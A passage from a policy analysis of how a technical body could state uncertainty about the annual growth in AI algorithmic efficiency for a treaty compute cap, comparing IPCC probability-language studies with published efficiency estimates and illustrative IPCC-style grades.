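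Adding a word to a number may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe an earlier experiment on the risks of a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risk far more when they read a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number. For a compute cap, this evidence favours a plain percentage wherever the technical body can justify one. If the body has too little evidence for a percentage, a word is still useful, but readers will interpret it in very different ways.

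### Positive and negative wording

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. "There is a small probability of a flood" draws attention to the possibility that a flood will happen, while "a flood is unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it will not. For low probabilities, the IPCC scale uses only the second kind of phrase, called negative. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds in eight experiments with 4,150 British residents.

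In one experiment, 481 people read that a scientist in a televised discussion had called a certain temperature rise "unlikely", or had said there was "a small possibility" of it. They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%. But 48% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

The same participants looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose a value to complete the sentence. For "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". People who had correctly answered questions about the graph did this as often as people who had not, so technical competence may not prevent this misreading.

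Another experiment, with 802 people, attributed a forecast about 3°C of warming to the IPCC. Participants estimated how many out of 100 scientists would agree with it:

- 42 when warming was "unlikely" to reach 3°C
- 59 when there was "a small probability" that it would
- 62 when there was "a 10–33% probability" that it would
- 40 when it was "likely" that warming would not reach 3°C

The number worked about as well as the positive phrase, and replacing "unlikely" with "likely not" did not help. If a technical body wrote that *g* was "unlikely" to exceed 10, some delegates might conclude that no study had found a value that high and that experts disagreed about it. Writing "There is a 10–33% probability that *g* exceeds 10" would be safer.

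In the experiment with 802 participants, the wording made no difference to how worried people were. In a later experiment with 873 participants, it changed perceived agreement about temperature forecasts for low emissions but not for high emissions, and it had no significant effect on perceived agreement about winter rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues found that wording mattered less when the forecast went beyond what people already expected. They did not test scientists or policymakers.

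### Severity, vagueness and translation

The severity of an event can also change how people interpret a probability word. Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag that found this effect, and also found that writers and readers interpret the words differently. Patt and Schrag suspected that these differences lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. One possible reason is that readers expect writers to use stronger words when more is at stake, and discount them accordingly. For the same reason, readers might discount the probability words in a finding about algorithms that could make a dangerous model cheap to train.

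Mandel and Irwin also tested a related prediction, that people distinguish probability words better when the outcome is favourable, as some earlier studies had found. They told half their participants that 500 of the 1,000 civilians might survive and the other half that 500 might die, but the wording made no difference. This does not contradict Patt and Schrag, because both descriptions refer to the same outcome and differ only in emphasis.

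Vague descriptions of the event cause a separate problem. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of a stated height. Budescu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what counts as extreme affected how people read "likely", although severity or other differences between the sentences could also explain the result. They advise authors to define events as precisely as possible. Readers could dispute both the event and the probability in "Algorithmic efficiency is likely to rise substantially", but only the probability in "*g* is likely to exceed 3".

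Translation adds to the disagreement. *Lost in translation?* (2013) compared Chinese and British members of the public. British readings differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readings differed much more and varied more from person to person. This matters for a cap because the United States and China would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft. In the 2014 study, the word-plus-number format made readings more similar across languages, probably because numbers don't need to be translated.

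### Evidence on professional readers

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public, whereas the readers of a compute cap would be delegates, regulators and company lawyers. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, made a similar point when the 2014 study appeared. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms in the latest summary and that none had "raised any serious objection". But the lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. People tend to assume that others read a probability word as they do, so two delegates can approve the same sentence without discovering that they interpret it differently.

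The best evidence on people who know the scales comes from IPCC authors. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed authors working on the sixth assessment and its special reports. The survey reached 346 people in 2018, many of whom skipped questions. Authors gave a probability range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. The share of ranges that fell within the IPCC's definition was:

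| | High confidence | Medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

These authors did much better than the Illinois volunteers, whose ranges for the same two terms fell within the definitions in only 5–16% of cases when the text contained no numbers. But even though the authors' job was to write the terms, at least half of their ranges fell at least partly outside the definitions for every combination.

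When a finding was labelled "medium confidence", authors' probability ranges became wider and moved towards 50%. Many authors seem to treat the label as a reason to weaken the likelihood, whereas Helgeson and colleagues propose treating it as a rating of the probability statement. If the technical body had already chosen a weaker likelihood term because of its doubts, delegates who read "*g* is likely to exceed 3 (medium confidence)" in the same way would discount the finding a second time.

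Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the 2010 guidance, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When choosing a confidence level, authors gave somewhat more weight to evidence than to agreement. When evidence was robust, 14% declined to choose a level if agreement was low, compared with 3% if agreement was high. A body estimating *g* would recruit mainly computer scientists and economists. Few of them would have used the scales before, so it would need to train them.

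Intelligence analysts, whose work involves reading and writing probability words, have similar difficulties. Ho and colleagues found that analysts understood one another better with definitions based on how analysts actually use the words than with their organisations' official lists.

Only one of these experiments involved international negotiators, and it tested charts. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, more than half of them active negotiators. The policymakers estimated the probabilities of several ranges of warming by 2100, then did so again for a particular emissions path after seeing climate model forecasts for it. Only 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly. Most moved towards them but stayed closer to their original beliefs. A comparison group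 of 140 business students moved more towards the forecasts than the policymakers did. Among the policymakers, active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the others.

The researchers suggest that negotiators may hesitate to report a belief that conflicts with their country's position. Some may also have doubted that countries would follow the emissions path the forecast assumed, in which case their answers were not simply a rejection of the science. Delegates can understand a forecast and still give it little weight, and clearer terms would not change that.

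Policymakers gave answers closer to the forecasts when the chart showed each model's result as a dot as well as the overall range. The dots had no such effect on the students, so results from students may not predict what works for negotiators. A technical body could use the same design for *g*, plotting every published estimate beside the body's own range.

*Defogging Climate Change Communication* (Amelung, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) argues that policymakers will act on the gist of a summary and ignore its exact numbers. It draws on medical research in which experienced cardiologists judge patients' risk more accurately than students do while using less of the information. If this holds for negotiators, a delegate may remember only that efficiency is "rising fast", however the summary presents the estimate. The argument is somewhat plausible for ministers and ambassadors, but nobody has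 tested it on readers of IPCC summaries.

The error rates of lay readers are a poor guide to how company lawyers and regulators would read the terms, because they have to work from the exact text and would look up a defined term. No experiment has measured their error rates. Readers also don't always check a definition when they can. When Mandel and Irwin offered participants a second look at NATO's definitions before they answered, only 55% took it. Those who looked again interpreted the words more accurately, but still less accurately than people who had the range in the sentence.

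## What the estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure, and how far apart they are

Published central estimates of *g* range from about 1.6 to 20, and their stated intervals run from 1.5 to 200. Scarce data explain part of this spread. The studies also measure different things, and some suggest that *g* depends on how much compute a developer uses.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The lead author, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is not the Ho who studied probability words. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The team used 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection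 of English text.

They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the analyst fits to the data.

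This formula has no term for better algorithms, so the team added time. They multiplied *N* by e^(*at*) and *D* by e^(*bt*), where *t* is the number of years since a reference date. A later model then counts as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the effective compute of a model of fixed size grows each year by a factor of *g* = e^(*a*+*b*). In the fit, the required compute halved about every 8 months. A halving time of *T* months means that *g* = 2^(12/*T*), so 8 months corresponds to 2.8, which people usually round to 3.

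The result depends on the form of the statistical model. The team tried about 90 versions and chose one that predicted left-out AI models well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Versions in which better algorithms change the exponents *α* and *β* did almost as well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. These versions describe a different kind of progress, in which the gain from an algorithm depends on the scale of training. The data give little basis for choosing between the two kinds.

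Developers also increased compute while they improved algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate. The estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, but the team did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in the data.

The model also falsely assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an essay that Epoch AI published in February 2026.

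### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other common method, which needs no scaling law, starts with a capability level, such as a score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). An analyst lists the models that reach that level in order of release and keeps each one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope gives *g* for that level. The analyst repeats this for other levels and takes the median or average of the results.

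Each line passes through only a handful of models, so the results can be absurd. In an example from Ho's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, applied this method in 2025 to models released since 2023. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The values for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. Their median was 16, but an average weighted by his trust in each level was close to 60. He judged the overall value to be 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The draft agreement had assumed a factor of 3.

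### The main estimates side by side

Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D*, with a score of about 50% when the two are equal. Exam boards use similar statistics to compare candidates who took different exams.

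To estimate *g*, the team needed to know how much capability rises with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They estimated this from families of similar models, mainly 12 models in Meta's Llama series, and attributed the remaining differences between models to algorithms. Their main estimate of *g* was 6, but a different regression gave 20, and lines through the models that needed the least compute gave about 10.

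*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, judged by how long they take people. The paper models time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Ho's essay lists its estimate as 3.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 study left out. Ho did not calculate the interval from a model and wrote that the guess could change from day to day.

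| Estimate | Method | Central *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with a time term | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of time horizon | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), alternative regression | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
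| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Lines through the cheapest models | 10 | 2–400 (lowest and highest values) |
| Scher (2025) | Lines through the cheapest models, then judgment | 20 (median of lines: 16) | 2–200 (80%) |
| Ho (2026) | Judgment from all the evidence | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The ranges differ in both coverage and meaning. An 80% interval leaves out 10% of the probability on each side, compared with 5% for a 90% interval and 2.5% for a 95% interval. Scher's and Ho's intervals express a degree of belief, while the 95% intervals come from statistical procedures.

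Every range in the table includes the values from 7 to 40. The agreement is weaker than it seems, because Ho worked on three of the five sources and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. Errors in those figures could affect several estimates at once.

Ho calculated a *g* of 2 to 5 per year from a simple comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

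### How the interval of the 2024 study changed

The 2024 study's central estimate, a halving every 8 months, is the same in the preprint and the published version, but the published interval is much wider. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a *g* of 1.8 to 5.3. The version published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, according to its official abstract, equivalent to a *g* of 1.5 to 64. The interval widened even though a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis.

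Both versions contain two calculations of the halving time. One uses only the team's preferred model, and the other pools the results of several models:

| Version | Preferred model | Pooled models | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3, 95%) | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6, 95%) | 8 months (5–14, 95%) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3, 90%) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5, 95%) | 8 months (2–22, 90%) |

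The interval appears to have changed mainly because the team switched calculations. The interval in the preprint's abstract matches the preferred model, while the NeurIPS abstract's matches the pooled models. The pooled interval was already wide in the preprint, with a fast end of 1.5 months. It covers some of the structural uncertainty because it includes disagreement between models.

The data also changed, and Ho attributes the wider interval to this in a note to his 2026 essay. He adds that Whitfill found an error in the study's code, but that correcting it made little difference. The preferred model's halving time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months in the new results, which raises *g* from 2.7 to 3.9. The abstract's central estimate stayed at 8 months only because it was now based on the pooled models.

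Ho's 2026 table gives the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, which is the NeurIPS interval converted from months to annual factors rather than a third result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call it a 90% interval in the NeurIPS abstract but call almost the same range a 95% interval in the body of the paper, and Ho's table also uses 95%. They also warn readers to be skeptical of the fast end. A technical body using the study would have to find out whether the interval covers 90% or 95% of the probability and decide how seriously to take a *g* of 64.

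### Catch-up and frontier progress

The methods also measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms would bring to the most capable models if compute stayed the same.

Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress, because an analyst needs only release dates, training compute and scores. To measure frontier progress, an analyst has to guess at something that never happened, such as how well a model trained in 2012 could have performed with the compute of 2023. Researchers usually do this by extrapolating from small models.

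Catch-up is probably faster. Later developers know that the capability is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can use the first model to train their own. The first model may also have been inefficient, in which case a rival can match it with less compute and no new algorithm. When Scher removed two models widely thought to have used compute inefficiently, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, although the median stayed at 16.

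Catch-up progress matters most for a cap as low as MIRI's. Existing models far exceed the proposed limit, so many of the capabilities the cap is meant to prevent already exist, and governments would need to know how soon a legal training run could reproduce them. Scher's figure is therefore more relevant than the 2024 study's, although Scher's has a weaker statistical basis. For capabilities that no model has yet reached, governments would need an estimate of frontier progress.

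### Distillation, better data and post-training

Distillation is one reason catch-up can be fast. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and estimates of training compute usually include only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of its training compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, because the compute spent on the larger model they are trained from also contributes to the result. Developers often do not disclose distillation, so the exclusion cannot be complete. Excluding distilled models may also be the wrong choice for a compute cap, because large models trained before a treaty would still exist, and anyone with access to them could use them to train a smaller model within the cap.

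Better data may explain more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and synthetic text from other models. Ho points out that a tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too much for the changes in their design. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from data, although he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

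In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly available training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both gave an annual factor of 1.57, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65.

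Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap when measured in compute. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold over the six years, but the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold.

The result may not hold for large models. Small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train a large model. The experiment also did not include synthetic data or data written by experts. Even so, it suggests that restricting research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft does, would leave out a large source of progress unless the restriction also covered work on data.

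The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and the others capture only part of its effect because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Ho lists an informal estimate from Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training improves efficiency threefold each year. If that were right and the gains were independent of those in earlier training, a *g* of 3 would become 9. Ho also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-time gain of about 10 times on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of that gain comes from using more inference compute.

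### Gains that grow with compute

*g* can apply to every developer only if algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important ones do not. They first removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. These innovations explained a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations taken from the literature explained a further factor of less than 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study unexplained.

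They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. For each design, they fitted a power law relating training compute to the loss above an unavoidable minimum. The exponent was −0.093 for a modern transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A small-scale experiment would therefore miss most of the advantage at large scale.

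In a text revised in autumn 2026, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The main ones were the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

This estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the trend by almost five orders of magnitude to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. These gains correspond to a *g* of about 1.8 and 2.6. The researchers may also have tuned the LSTMs less well than an expert would,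 which would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. They did not test data or post-training.

Scale dependence also makes *g* depend on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same recent design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. The apparent progress relative to LSTMs comes entirely from increasing compute, since the design never changes. A technical body would need to choose a single reference algorithm before it could compare estimates from different years.

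Under a cap, the largest legal training run stops growing, so the relevant rate is how fast efficiency improves at fixed compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates this rate from the first version of the experiments. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain was 155 times, which the essay converts to a doubling of efficiency about every 13 months. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. The essay concludes that a firm cap would work better than MIRI's assumption of 3 suggests, and that the case for banning research is weaker.

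The annual rate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the period chosen. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, which gives a *g* of about 1.9. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58. The choice of period matters this much because most of the gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers. An annual average is also little help in predicting when the next such switch will occur.

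Gundlach found a similar rate in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. From 2019 to 2026, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year with the training data held constant, or about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data. Some winning techniques work only for models of that size, and contestants may have tuned their methods to the contest.

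These experiments are evidence that *g* could be below 3 at fixed compute, but their budget of 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's cap of 10^24, too small to show whether *g* is below 3 at the cap. Forethought also cites studies in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, have a 7- to 20-fold advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2-fold advantage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may also work better in large models, though nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with scale.

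Whitfill and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows that progress too. In the model, if compute grew only as fast as OpenAI projected, an AI agent that could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The researchers describe their experimental support as limited, and their model assumes that better software alone cannot make progress accelerate without limit.

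### Perplexity as a yardstick

Estimates of *g* also depend on how researchers decide that two models are equally capable. The 2024 study used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and increases with the model's loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers have reported perplexity for many years, so it can be used to compare models from 2012 and 2023, which no modern benchmark could do. It also changes smoothly, whereas benchmark scores can stay near zero and then rise quickly.

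Perplexity scores can only be compared when they are measured on the same text. They also depend on how a model divides text into tokens and how much preceding text it can see. Patel and Han rejected perplexity for their main comparison because they were changing the training data, and a model better predicts text that resembles its training data. One commenter on their study objected that perplexity, or something like it, is the usual way to compare models at this stage of training.

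Perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous, which is a more serious problem for a cap. Post-training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a treaty defined equal capability by perplexity, the technical body would have a stable measure that missed many of the recent gains.

Benchmarks capture more of those gains, but developers can more easily train for the tests, which would make *g* look higher than it is. Ho thinks this justifies only a small downward adjustment, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. On the combined scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a model's score depends less on any one test, but the scale still reduces capability to a single number. Anthropic's models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving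 images. If a treaty were mainly about one dangerous skill, *g* for that skill could differ from the average.

### Falling prices

The price of AI can fall much faster than the training compute it requires. Gundlach compares the 2019 training of GPT-2's largest version, which cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, with the researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication, which cost $672. The price fell by a factor of about 70, but training compute fell by a factor of only about 3. Cheaper hardware accounts for a further factor of roughly 10, and better use of the chips for about 2. These figures are rough, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how long the original training run was. A cap set in FLOP would need adjusting only for the threefold fall in training compute.

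The cost of using a finished model is a separate measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of progress: the halving every 8 months, a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The numbers are similar, but the last is based on what users pay to run models. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train it, so price data support a *g* of 3 only indirectly.

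### Has progress accelerated?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and the test was too weak to detect a modest change. Ho suggested in 2026 that post-training may have sped up progress in recent years. Gundlach reports that the NanoGPT speedrun has also become faster recently.

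On the combined benchmark scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho, Denain and colleagues propose using the scale to detect a sudden acceleration. But capability also rises when developers use more compute, so an acceleration on this scale would not necessarily mean that *g* had increased.

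AI systems that do AI research could raise *g*. Economists describe the effect with a parameter *r*, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, these systems could improve the software that runs them and progress would keep accelerating, even with no additional hardware. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that many are based on a *g* of 3, so a *g* of 10 would make them several times higher. But the estimates also count gains from research that may have come from larger training runs, and in that case the true value would be lower.

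Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is unlikely because compute would limit it, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. Work on data may be easier to automate than the search for new architectures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could improve a dataset by training models on many versions of it and keeping the best one.

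The estimates in the table are based on models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether AI-assisted research changed *g* in 2026. A technical body that relied on them would be setting a cap for the coming year based on progress in earlier years.

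## Which IPCC terms the efficiency estimates would earn

Nobody appears to have graded estimates of the annual efficiency factor *g* in IPCC terms. The four grades below are illustrative and based on the published estimates, and another team could reasonably assign different ones. Here, *g* is the rate for language models at capability levels that some model has already reached, with post-training included.

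| Statement | Criterion | Evidence and agreement | Finding in IPCC form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* is above 1 | B (direction known) | Robust evidence, high agreement | The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year (very high confidence) |
| *g* is above 2 | D (range known) | Medium evidence, medium agreement | The compute needed likely falls by more than half each year (medium confidence) |
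| *g* is between 2 and 50 | D (range known) | Medium evidence, medium agreement | *g* is likely between 2 and 50 (medium confidence) |
| *g* will be about 10 next year | A (poorly understood) | Limited evidence, low agreement | There is limited evidence and low agreement that *g* will be about 10 next year |

### The direction and the factor of two

Statistical fits to published models, controlled training experiments, a public speed contest and comparisons between pairs of models all indicate that *g* is above 1. Anson Ho's literature survey, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found stated ranges running from about 1.1 to 300, so even the lowest value implied some progress. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues also compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and estimated gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the study's capability scale, with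 a median of about 0.4.

Under criterion B, authors should explain why they do not expect a change in the opposite direction. Developers can still use an old method after someone publishes a better one, so the least compute known to be enough for a capability can fall or stay level but can hardly rise. The weakest part of the finding is "each year". Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture, so a year without such a change might bring very little improvement. But even a small improvement makes the statement true, and authors could reasonably state it as a fact without a grade.

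The claim that *g* is above 2 is harder to grade. The central values of the observational estimates are all about 3 or higher, and the smallest annual reduction that Ho and colleagues observed directly was twofold. The experiments give lower figures, mostly between 1.6 and 2.2. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues measured a total gain of only 7.9 times at the performance of a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, which averages about 1.2 times a year over 2012 to 2023. The experiments make the evidence inconsistent, but they do not refute a higher value, because they leave out post-training and use a tiny fraction of the compute that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

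Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and a strict team might rate it as limited. A medium rating seems fairer because the evidence is of several types and most support a *g* above 2. "Likely" is also a modest claim, since it requires a probability of only 66%.

### An 80% interval supports "likely"

Ho's best guess for *g* was 10, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. That 80% probability is high enough to call the range "likely" but below the 90% that "very likely" requires.

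That is one person's interval, however. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher forecast 20 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The two forecasts can be compared by treating each as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the numbers because each central value lies midway between its limits on that scale. The curves imply these probabilities:

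| Claim | Ho | Scher |
|---|---|---|
| *g* is between 5 and 20 | 42% | 28% |
| *g* is between 2 and 50 | 80% | 60% |
| *g* is above 2 | 90% | 90% |
| *g* is below 200 | 99% | 90% |

Scher's forecast gives the range from 2 to 50 a probability of about 60%, too low for "likely". The average of the two forecasts is 70%, just above the boundary. The finding therefore depends on how much weight a technical body gives each forecaster, which is one reason to give it only medium confidence.

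Both forecasters put the probability that *g* is above 2 at 90% or more, which would permit "very likely". The illustrative grade is lower because the experiments point to smaller values and the two forecasts rest partly on the same data. It is still no lower than the third statement's grade, as consistency requires, because *g* is above 2 whenever it is between 2 and 50.

A wider claim can justify a higher grade. Under both forecasts, *g* is very likely below 200, and the few published values above that come from lines fitted to a handful of models. A team could say "*g* is very likely below 200" with high confidence. But Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings so general that "they lose substantive meaning". At a *g* of 200, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 5 × 10^21 within a year to hold capability constant, while at a *g* of 1 it would not have to change. Knowing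 only that *g* lies between those values would hardly help anyone revise a cap.

The claim that *g* will be about 10 next year needs a definition of "about 10" before anyone can grade it. If "about 10" means between 5 and 20, the forecasts give it an average probability of 35%, which falls in the range for "about as likely as not". But the IPCC doesn't allow authors to use that term to express a lack of knowledge, which is the main problem here. Central estimates range from about 1.6 in small experiments to 16 or more in Scher's analysis, and most of the data end in 2025 or earlier.

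Conditions may also have changed since then. According to Globaïa, the independent evaluator METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping researchers and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Doubling the pace of efficiency gains would square *g*, from 3 to 9 or from 10 to 100, because the gains compound. METR's estimate covers one company and does not isolate training efficiency, so it cannot be used to set a new value for *g*. But it weakens the case for extending an old value by another year, so criterion A, with no confidence level or probability, fits best.

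### How independent the studies are

Ho argues that several methods all show rapid progress and that this is probably not a coincidence. He adds that AI companies have reported similar rates in computer vision. His argument supports a *g* of "several times a year", but the studies have more in common than their different methods suggest.

Most of the observational estimates share an author (Ho) or Epoch AI's compute figures. Even Gundlach and colleagues, who trained their own models, relied on Epoch AI's data for how fast the largest training runs had grown. Studies that depend on public compute estimates also have similar gaps in their data. In the online discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher acknowledged that the analysis omits proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well, and expected the omission to make the result too low.

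Some apparent confirmations only repeat an earlier result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a *g* of about 3 and cites the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. A technical body should count the two as one estimate. The same researchers also appear in more than one source. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international review of AI safety research, lists Ho among its writers.

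The three similar rates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are weak confirmation too. One comes from the same 2024 study, one measures the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, who may have drawn on Anthropic's private data but did not show how.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* estimates are equally precise and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

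*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for studies of *g*, so 0.6 is only an example, but adding more studies based on the same database would clearly help less than adding one with new data.

The most independent evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train models themselves. These mostly give a *g* near 2 or below, so the independent lines of evidence agree on the direction of change but not its size. That supports very high confidence for the first statement and only medium confidence for the next two.

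### Why a 95% interval may not earn "very likely"

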